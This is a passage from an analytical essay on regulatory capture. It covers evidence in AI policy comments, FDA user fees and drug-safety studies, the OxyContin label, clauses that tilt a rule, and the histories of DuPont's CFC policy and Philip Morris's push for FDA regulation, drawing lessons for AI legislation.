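The study of public comments by Tran and colleagues, which found that businesses cite less evidence than others, gives an idea of how much checkable evidence AI companies provide. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish their notices, for AI-related notices that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These came from 10 agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped attachments of less than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with mass mailings, and used a language model to extract citations from the rest. They checked its work against about 100 hand-labelled comments, and it did fairly well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale that penalises both missed and invented citations.

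A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Companies mostly cited websites, and cited 83 per cent fewer research articles than websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, which suggests that firms leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

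Self-citation depended more on the individual organisation than on its sector, though Tran and colleagues had expected companies to rely most on their own work. Of 779 commenters, 56 per cent cited themselves at least once, and 38 commenters produced over half of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

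These results weaken the case for letting companies help draft rules. Companies are worth listening to because they know things nobody else does, but officials can't check comments that rest on a company's own experience. The count may miss some of what companies offer, since a website can host a serious technical report, and a company's best evidence may be internal test results that it never cites.

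### Drug guidelines that regulators and companies write together

Drug regulators depend less on what companies choose to cite. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers can reanalyse the data. The regulators also see many companies' applications, so they know things that no single company does.

Before 1990, companies often had to repeat tests because the authorities in Europe, Japan and the United States asked for slightly different ones. That year the three regions' regulators and drug industry associations founded the International Conference on Harmonisation. It became the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 2015, and regulators and associations from other countries have since joined.

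An ICH guideline begins in a working group, where experts from agencies and companies draft and agree on a technical document. The regulators then adopt it as a draft, publish it for comment in their own regions and revise it. Only the regulators make the final decision, and each puts the guideline into effect under its own law. In the United States it becomes FDA guidance, which isn't formally binding, though a company that ignores it has to persuade the agency that another method is as good.

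A 1994 guideline on the safety of drugs for long-term use illustrates what such groups decide. For conditions that are not life-threatening, it recommends that companies test a drug on about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Companies know what it costs to keep patients in a trial for a year, and regulators know which side effects earlier trials missed. Outsiders can check some of the reasoning. If a serious side effect affected 3 per cent of patients within a year, the chance of seeing no cases among 100 patients would be about 5 per cent, so finding none makes a rate that high unlikely.

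The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that regulators and companies in the ICH had used talk of innovation and scientific progress to justify looser standards for testing drugs on animals. One disputed issue was how long toxicity tests on animals other than rodents should last. The FDA had generally wanted 12 months and European regulators had accepted six, and the 1998 guideline settled on nine. The working group had reviewed past studies to see which toxic effects appeared only late, so nine months wasn't simply the midpoint, but a compromise between two regulators' existing rules isn't evidence that either was right.

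The ICH meets several of the model's conditions for useful drafting. The companies' bias is well known, and the regulators have their own data and make the final decision. But the industry associations mostly share the same bias, and patients have no equivalent seat in the group that writes the first draft.

### User fees and review deadlines

US companies have more direct influence over how fast the FDA works. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies pay fees that fund drug reviews, and the agency commits to deadlines. The goal is to decide 90 per cent of applications within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. The law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, the agency and industry negotiate the fees and performance goals, and Congress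 decides the final language.

By the time Congress receives the agreement, much of the drafting is done. The package for the 2022 renewal, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), contained proposed statutory text, a marked-up copy of the existing law, the performance goals and a summary of public comments.

Preparations for the next renewal followed the same course. The agency held a public meeting in July 2025, and by early January 2026 FDA's *PDUFA VIII* listed 57 sessions with industry and three with patient groups, consumer advocates and others. In *BIO 2026*, Orelli (2026) counted 127 negotiating sessions in all. At the sixth meeting with outside groups, in April, consumer advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to FDA (2026) minutes. At the seventh, a half-hour call in May, FDA staff confirmed that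 negotiations with industry had closed (FDA, 2026).

Industry changed some terms. The FDA had considered a $10 million penalty for companies that run their first human trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that by April the plan had become a $2 million fee cut for companies that run them in the United States, though the agreement was not yet final. Industry also proposed revisions to the draft text on patient experience data at a February session, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*.

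The proposed commitment letter, which sets out the goals, became public in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) gave 16 October as the deadline for comments. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that the review goals would not change. Congress can still rewrite the deal, but the current law expires in September 2027, and without a renewal the FDA could no longer collect the fees. This pressure works much like the promise in the model not to correct the draft. After the November midterm elections, an FDA official said the results would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

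Reviews have become faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average at more than 29 months in 1992, and today's median at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, also reports that about 70 per cent of new medicines once reached patients abroad first, and that about 70 per cent now win their first approval in the United States. It credits the act for all of this. But the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the deadlines and how much from the extra staff.

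Industry's knowledge may have helped in smaller ways. The Chamber argues that factory problems are a leading cause of delay even when a drug's clinical data are strong, and it welcomes a new meeting about facilities three to six months before a company applies. Companies are well placed to notice these problems, and the FDA can check the claim against its own rejection letters.

### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

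In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 per cent later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind a US label can carry.

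The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, a senior official also said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, which would leave few others to compare them with. After Carpenter corrected the data, the rates were 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too. The gap is still large, but it rests on roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change it a lot.

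A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began with the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, a pending application was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and that likelihood fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and moved to the tenth when the deadline was shortened to 10 months. It is hard to explain this pattern except by the deadlines.

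The researchers then examined 337 drugs from the deadline era. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. They adjusted for the disease a drug treats, its priority status, how many drugs already treated the same disease, and the company's experience. They suspect that the agency runs out of time for the final discussions, when it settles warnings and the plan for managing risks.

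Three economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding factors and contained clear errors, and that with clean data the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had its own record to defend, but anyone with the data can test the criticism. Hard cases may also take longer to review, in which case they would reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble later even if nobody had rushed.

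Research on other kinds of haste has found results similar to Carpenter's. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes a study that found more adverse effects among drugs approved during surges in approvals, such as the one each December. Differences in the disease, market size or priority status did not explain this, and the December drugs were no more novel than others. The shift in the timing of approvals is well established, and some harm to safety seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

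Even if the deadlines did cause harm, that would not prove the bargain was bad, since patients who needed a new drug got it sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Their stronger point is that a missed deadline is visible at once and can lose the agency fees, while the harm from a rushed decision appears years later and is hard to trace. Negotiators who want measurable goals will therefore tend to choose speed. The new draft letter at least lets the FDA extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion.

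### One unverified sentence on the OxyContin label

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a tablet that Purdue Pharma had designed to release the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours. A drug's label is the official text on how to use it, and the company and the FDA agree on its wording. OxyContin's label included the statement that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", without identifying who believed this.

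Patrick Radden Keefe reported in the New Yorker in 2017 that Purdue had run no clinical study of whether people were less likely to abuse the tablets. The sentence was based on an inference that slow-release tablets would be abused less because people who misuse opioids want a rapid high, which these tablets don't provide. FDA officials later told congressional investigators that they had also relied on the record of MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet sold in the US since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. That record was some evidence, but it concerned a different drug.

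The inference also held only for intact tablets, because anyone who crushed one could get the whole dose at once. In 2007 an affiliated company, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug. The agreed facts included a Purdue study that recovered about 68 per cent of the oxycodone from a 10-milligram tablet by crushing it in water and drawing the liquid into a syringe. A regulator could easily have learned this by asking for such a test before approval.

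It is still unclear who first proposed the sentence. Curtis Wright, the FDA examiner who oversaw the application, left the agency soon afterwards and joined Purdue within two years. According to a Justice Department memo described in Keefe's *Empire of Pain* (2021), Purdue employees rented a room near Wright's office and spent days helping him write the agency's reviews. This looks like capture, though it doesn't establish that anyone intended the label to mislead.

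The rest of the application shows that the company's involvement wasn't the whole problem. Purdue had to support its claims about pain relief with trials that FDA reviewers could examine, but for the claim about abuse, from which it had a great deal to gain, it offered a plausible story that no rival expert challenged. The sentence was useful to the sales force, and OxyContin's annual sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000.

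In July 2001, after widespread reports of abuse, the FDA and Purdue removed the sentence. The new label carried a black-box warning that OxyContin's potential for abuse was similar to morphine's.

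## How a drafter can tilt a rule, with the case of DuPont and the ozone treaty

A single sentence on the OxyContin label misled people, and a statute has hundreds that a drafter could use the same way. A drafter can usually tilt a rule through its smaller clauses without changing the main duty, which everybody reads. Each of these clauses also has an innocent use, so the wording alone rarely reveals the motive.

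### Clauses that can carry a tilt

A rule's scope determines whom it binds, and AI laws usually set it by the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or both. A company gains if the threshold is just above its own level, or if the rule covers a rival and exempts everyone else. The usual argument for a threshold is a good one, since a university laboratory poses less danger than a giant company and cannot pay for a compliance department.

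A rule's scope also determines which firm in a supply chain bears the duty. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a maker of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular field. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe, while suitable standards for both firms make it safer and better than it would be with no rule. A developer that asks lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models may sincerely think that a hospital knows its patients best, but it is also asking them to put the duty on its customers.

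Definitions can exempt a company without naming it. According to Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Google told the European Union in 2021 that its planned AI Act should not cover open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, apart from high-risk and certain other uses. But people disagree about what "open-source" means for an AI model. Meta applies the term to its Llama models, and critics dispute it. Whoever writes the definition therefore decides which companies are exempt. Some exemption is still reasonable, because volunteers who publish code cannot control what strangers do with it.

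A rule also has to specify who checks compliance and who pays the checker. Some companies choose and pay the outside evaluators who test their models or safety practices. Yew and Judge compare this to credit-rating agencies, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. The innocent reason for the arrangement is that the state may be unable to do the evaluations itself. Clark (2020) argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments move more slowly than AI and have little money to keep up. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, also warned that voluntary schemes leave most of the power with companies that have a conflict of interest. A legislature could keep the outside expertise and remove much of the conflict by charging every developer a fee and letting an agency pick the evaluators.

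The standard of proof determines when the state may act. Suppose an agency estimates a 20 per cent chance that a new model will cause $10 billion of damage, and delaying its release would cost the developer $500 million. The expected damage is $2 billion, four times the cost of waiting. If the law lets the agency act only when damage is more likely than not, the agency must allow the release. Companies have a fair reason to want a demanding standard, since without one an official could stop a product on a hunch or to punish a political opponent.

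A legislature can put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says this approach is attractive because fixed rules go out of date and developers know more than regulators about which precautions work. It also warns of regulatory capture. Judging a safety case is subjective, which leaves more room for favours, and a regulator that never has to specify good practice may not learn what it is.

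Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It tilts a rule when the federal duty is weaker than the state duties it removes. A company can truthfully say that 50 reporting forms cost more than one and make nobody safer, but that argument only supports a single form. A broad preemption clause may also remove state duties that have no federal equivalent.

Some statutes are easier to tighten than others. Only the legislature can change a number fixed in the text, and it may not return to the subject for decades. If the statute lets an agency update the number, the rule can keep up with the technology, though a later administration can also loosen it. Businesses planning large investments have a legitimate reason to want stable rules.

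Timing clauses set when duties begin and how the rule treats products already on sale. A late date protects a company that is not ready, while an early one favours a company that already complies. A *grandfather clause* exempts existing plants or products, which puts the whole burden on newcomers. It can still be sensible, because rebuilding an old factory to comply often costs more than building a new one that does.

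### Raising rivals' costs

Several of these clauses work by raising competitors' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss now to drive competitors out, for an uncertain gain later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if none of them closes, because they cut their output and it can charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

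Suppose an AI law costs every company it covers $20 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 billion and 10 per cent for a start-up with sales of $200 million. If the cost keeps out a start-up that would have taken $100 million of profit from the large firm, the large firm gains $80 million net. Even if it isn't sure the law will keep the rival out, the large firm gains on average as long as the chance is better than one in five.

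A size exemption reverses the result. Suppose the legislature exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the line above which California's AI law SB 53 imposes its heavier duties. The start-up now pays nothing and enters the market. The large firm loses the $100 million and also pays the $20 million, so it is $20 million worse off than with no law. A large company that supports such an exemption gives up this particular advantage. The exemption doesn't help mid-sized firms, though. A competitor with revenue of $1 billion still pays 2 per cent of its revenue, ten times the large firm's share.

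A fixed cost of this kind helps the large firm only by keeping competitors out, because it doesn't change what competitors spend on serving one more customer. Other rules add a cost to each sale, for example by requiring a person to review every decision an AI system makes. These rules can raise the market price, and Salop and Scheffman showed that a dominant firm profits from this if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost. For a small change, the price rise is the rivals' extra cost per unit divided by 1 + *E*/((1 − *s*)*F*), where *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and *E* and *F* are how strongly demand and the rivals' output respond to price.

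If the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, *E* is 0.5 and *F* is 2, a rule that costs rivals $10 a unit raises the price by about $6.15. The firm gains if the rule costs it less than that per unit. If buyers are more willing to go without, so that *E* is 2, the price rises by only $2.86. A company therefore gains less from such a rule when its customers have good alternatives.

Coate and Kleit, in another FTC working paper, tested the theory behind this tactic against two well-known antitrust cases and found that it fit neither. They accept the theory in principle but call its practical uses "extremely limited". But their cases come from competition law, and a statute is probably a better tool than a private contract because the government enforces it against everyone. A dominant firm can also gain from a rule that adds nothing to its rivals' costs. Critics said this of the marketing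 limits supported by Philip Morris, which held about half the US cigarette market.

The public may also gain from the exclusion, because the competitor that cannot afford the tests may be the one most likely to release something dangerous.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few legislators would vote for a law that did nothing but burden a company's competitors. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, explained how laws with this effect can still win support. His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians got a respectable argument from one group and resources from the other, and regulators got a rule that was easy to administer.

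The two groups want different details in a rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle noted that Baptists might well have banned Sunday drinking too, which would have ruined the bootleggers. In his view, signs that both groups are at work include grandfather clauses, stricter limits for new plants, and standards that prescribe a technology instead of a result. His main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers to remove sulphur from the smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Mining interests in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, celebrated along with most environmental groups. Western miners of cleaner coal lost their advantage, and electricity customers paid for the equipment.

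By the 1990s, Yandle saw bootleggers "in Baptist costumes". For example, when critics in Congress attacked the tax subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, corn growers began to defend it as a remedy for global warming. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist with experience in government, finds alliances between the two groups under every administration, though the winning moral argument can vary a great deal.

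A safety-focused firm can sincerely support a rule that also gives it an advantage. Its founders may have started it because they feared the technology. They hire people who share that fear, and those people develop tests and publish safety plans. When a legislator asks what the law should require, they describe what they already do, because they think it is right. The law then costs the firm very little and its competitors a good deal, even if nobody at the firm thought about competitors.

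This arrangement loses a safeguard that existed in Yandle's story, where Baptists who disliked a clause could denounce the bootleggers in public. Here, the people who care most about safety work for the company that stands to gain, and they argue over the clause in private. Public criticism then has to come from independent groups, such as the safety advocates who objected to Anthropic's draft in October 2026.

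### DuPont's resistance to controls, 1974 to 1985

For a decade, the American chemical company DuPont opposed controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), one of its best-known products, and then it helped bring about a worldwide ban. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean electronic parts. DuPont sold them as Freon, and by the mid-1970s it had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

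*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives the fullest account of DuPont's response. DuPont and other producers spent $3–5 million on academic research and asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat, a standard of proof it had set itself. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 people.

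Customers acted sooner than the researchers. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, other brands followed, and US federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments did not, and European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market.

In the same years, DuPont was helping to write a different law. Irving Shapiro, its chief executive, thought the industry did itself more harm than good by fighting every environmental bill. In 1976 he told a senior vice-president to work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law that Senators Vitter and Udall set out to replace in 2015. He later said, without specifying for whom, that the act was "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it.

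In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users, to resist the proposal. The academy then cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the company had spent about $70 million on this research in the late 1970s. Customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs remained legal and cheap.

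### The 1986 shift, the Montreal Protocol and the phase-out pledge

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring, far faster than anyone had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran standard atmospheric models with growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up. That September, DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFC production.

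A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut over roughly ten years. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within a decade, and DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company favoured a treaty weakened by compromise over the stricter American law it expected without one.

In March 1988 a NASA panel, on which McFarland was the only industry member, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Within days DuPont went further and pledged to stop making CFCs altogether. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe found that the vice-president for external affairs had urged colleagues to act before another producer did, so that DuPont would get most of the credit.

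### Profit, science and the timing of DuPont's decision

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's economic interests, together with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation, shaped the treaty. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs had stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few firms could make them, because they required complex chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because the coolant was a small part of their costs. But customers still had no reason to switch, and a treaty could give them one.

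A company can sell much less in such a market and still earn more. If sales volume fell by 70 per cent and the price rose fivefold, revenue would increase by half. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace critique, quotes the director of the Freon division as seeing "tremendous market potential" in the coming restrictions on a $3 billion world market. It also cites Mostafa Tolba, who had led the UN's environment programme, for the view that the industry supported the treaty because its CFC patents had run out. Expired patents are a weak explanation for a change in 1986, because DuPont introduced CFCs in the 1930s and the original patents must have expired decades earlier. Company officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

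Other scholars give the scientists more credit. Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drew on more than 35 interviews and concluded that an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both the US government and DuPont, and that this changed the choices open to everyone else. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case, credits science, innovation and cooperation between companies and governments, and asks why DuPont did not rely on these in the early 1970s.

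Falkner rejects a purely economic explanation. The producers had fought regulation for over ten years, paid heavily to switch, and regarded the treaty as second best. CFCs also brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. That figure can be used for or against an economic explanation, since a company can easily give up so small a business but has little reason to build its policy around one. Falkner doesn't think the science settled the matter either. The 1988 NASA report did not prescribe a policy, and most companies that used CFCs still said the existing treaty was enough.

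The timing helps to separate these explanations. In both 1980 and 1986, CFCs were a poor business and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, which it dropped in the early 1980s. The ozone hole and the prospect of an American law were new by 1986, and they probably explain why DuPont moved when it did. Its commercial position explains why it could move before its rivals and why it wanted a worldwide treaty with a slow timetable. A treaty would also bind the European producers that had kept their aerosol sales. The clearest losers were small producers, mostly in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes. Governments later promised to help these countries obtain the technology but rejected compulsory licences.

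DuPont and the public both did well. Industrialised countries ended CFC consumption within about six and a half years, and scientists have since documented the ozone layer's recovery. Varchaver reports in *The ozone lesson* (Fortune, 2007) that the substitutes eventually made more money than Freon had.

### Where DuPont's interest and the public's parted

The interests diverged over what should replace CFCs. DuPont's quickest option was hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), related chemicals that also damage ozone, but less. The 1987 treaty did not restrict them, and DuPont planned to use them to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand. In 1990, when environmental groups asked Congress to ban many HCFCs, the company replied that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs for longer. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed CFCs to capture part of the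 producers' gains from scarcity.

Producers did better in the treaty talks. In 1990 the parties made a non-binding agreement that countries should stop using HCFCs by 2040 at the latest. In 1992 American lobbying won permission to use them in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. The 1995 revision moved the end date to 2020 but allowed another ten years of supply for existing equipment. Experts advising the parties had said that a 2015 end date was technically possible but that the cost would be unjustifiable.

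DuPont's argument for HCFCs was honest as far as it went, because a bridge to better chemicals is useful, but several industries found they did not need one. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. Electronics companies changed how they cleaned circuit boards or stopped cleaning them altogether, and world consumption of the CFC they had used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 that technology had 90 per cent of the German household refrigerator market. DuPont knew a great deal about fluorine chemistry but had less reason to know, or to tell legislators, how well its customers could manage without fluorine chemicals.

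DuPont was sometimes too slow on the CFC phase-out and sometimes ahead of regulators. In 1990 it doubted that the world could end CFC use by 1997, but two years later the treaty's parties chose 1996. By 1991, with substitutes to sell, DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. It planned to stop CFC production in 1994, but the US government, worried about drivers who needed coolant for their cars, asked it to continue for another year.

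The cycle began again with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which DuPont and others had developed as a longer-term replacement. HFCs don't harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In testimony to Congress, McFarland (2007, *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*) asked for a faster end to HCFCs and a cap on HFCs weighted by their warming effect. A year earlier, DuPont had announced that it had found replacements for the main car coolant that had about 3 per cent of its warming effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager who said of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Governments agreed to phase down HFCs at Kigali in 2016, a year after DuPont had spun off the business as Chemours.

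Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas with 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, and a UN scheme paid some factories in developing countries to destroy it. China wanted newer factories to qualify. In his testimony, McFarland objected that the payments were worth more than the HCFC-22 itself, so companies might build factories just to collect them. He had a good point, but accepting it would also have denied a subsidy to DuPont's competitors.

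### Safety work as an argument against oversight

In the 1970s, DuPont asked legislators to wait for firmer science. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies now use their own safety research to similar effect. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that companies can use technology to escape existing law or to influence future law. As an example of escape, they cite methods that train a model on people's devices without collecting their data. Google told the EU that such methods would make it hard to show regulators the datasets the draft AI Act asked for.

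Yew and Judge's main example of influence on future law is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to take extra precautions after certain results, but say the science is too young for detailed law. Anthropic's 2024 letter about a California bill called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund research to mature the science, which makes their voluntary commitments look more credible. Yew and Judge add that the UK's state-run AI safety institute often keeps its test results private, so the public may be reassured by checks it cannot see.

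The two claims are hard to reconcile. If a test is good enough for a company to decide whether to release a model, a law could at least require the company to run it and publish the result. The companies' best answer is that a statute might require a test that researchers will have abandoned within a year. That is a reason to leave the specific method out of the statute, but not a reason to leave out the duty to test and publish the results.

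Still, the theory explains less than it seems to. Yew and Judge say they are not claiming that the safety techniques are ineffective. They show how safety work can serve a company's interest in weak rules, but so can almost anything a company does well, and they offer little evidence of how often safety work has changed a rule. Their clearest case of a company getting what it asked for is the EU's open-source exemption, which rested mostly on an argument about innovation.

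Opponents of AI rules also tend to use other arguments. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around four AI policy events from 2023 to 2025 and identified 249 instances of capture, by its own broad definition. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the dominant view is that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Opponents could still make those arguments if every company closed its safety team, and officials would then have fewer tests to write into a law.

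DuPont's history supports part of each position. Its research programme in the 1970s helped it argue for delay. But the industry had built a reliable system for reporting how much CFC it produced, and DuPont's scientists learned from those figures in 1986 that use was climbing again. The company acted on them only after British researchers had found the ozone hole and the EPA had begun discussing an 85 per cent cut.

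## How backing regulation repairs a reputation, with the case of Philip Morris

DuPont backed limits on CFCs partly because it had substitutes to sell. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, wanted a better reputation when it began asking Congress in 2000 to regulate tobacco. About half of American adults thought badly of the company at the time. Its files, which lawsuits later made public, describe how its executives expected regulation to help.

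### From request to reassurance

A distrusted firm can use regulation to repair its reputation in four steps. First, it announces that it wants a regulator. Some legislators, journalists and campaigners then begin to treat it as a responsible company they can work with. This gives it a part in negotiating the law, where it can ask for limits on the regulator's powers. Once the law passes, the firm can answer doubts about its products by pointing to the regulator, which further improves its reputation.

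Asking for regulation helps repair a company's reputation because people expect companies to resist it, so the company seems to be acting against its own interest. How much trust the request deserves depends on how likely an unreformed company would be to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public sees a 20 per cent chance that a tobacco company has really changed, and that a changed company would ask for regulation 90 per cent of the time. If an unchanged company would ask only 10 per cent of the time, the request should raise the public's estimate to 69 per cent. If an unchanged company would ask 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 22 per cent.

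A company that hasn't changed its behavior will readily call for regulation if doing so carries little risk, as is the case when it names no terms. Even naming specific terms may carry little risk, because few people outside lobbying firms and legislators' offices study the clauses that determine how much a law will hurt. A firm can therefore get credit for wanting a strict law while it works for a mild one. It may also gain if the law raises its rivals' costs, but it doesn't need that to repair its reputation.

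### Philip Morris changes sides, 1996 to 2000

In August 1996 the FDA issued its first rule on cigarettes, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The rule restricted sales to minors and much of the advertising that children see. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four, holding that Congress had never given the agency this power. The Court reasoned that the FDA may allow drugs and devices on the market only if they are safe and effective, so it would have had to ban cigarettes, which Congress plainly did not intend.

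The tobacco companies had already shown they could accept regulation on their own terms. In 1997 they agreed to limited FDA authority as part of a proposed $368.5 billion settlement with state attorneys general. The Senate then turned the settlement into a tougher bill that would have cost them $516 billion over 25 years. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007), a study for Congress, reports that the companies spent $40 million on advertising that helped defeat the bill.

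Philip Morris announced its change of policy a few weeks before the Court ruled. Barker, in *Thank You for Regulating*, dates the decision to February 2000, but preparation had begun by 1998. That year Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, wrote a confidential 23-page paper, which the tobacco-documents researcher Anne Landman has summarised. He proposed that the government make sure manufacturing added no extra risk to cigarettes and inform smokers about the remaining risks, which adults would continue to accept. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, suspect that the paper was meant to move responsibility for warning smokers, and some of the legal liability, from the companies to the state.

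Staff continued this work while the company's lawyers were fighting the FDA in court. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* quotes a 1999 presentation in which staff wrote that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on how to measure the harm from modified cigarettes.

### What the company's polls found

The best evidence about the company's motives comes from McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. They searched for discussions of regulation in internal documents that a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states had forced tobacco companies to release. They retrieved more than 18,000 documents and found about 3,000 relevant, mostly from 2000 and 2001.

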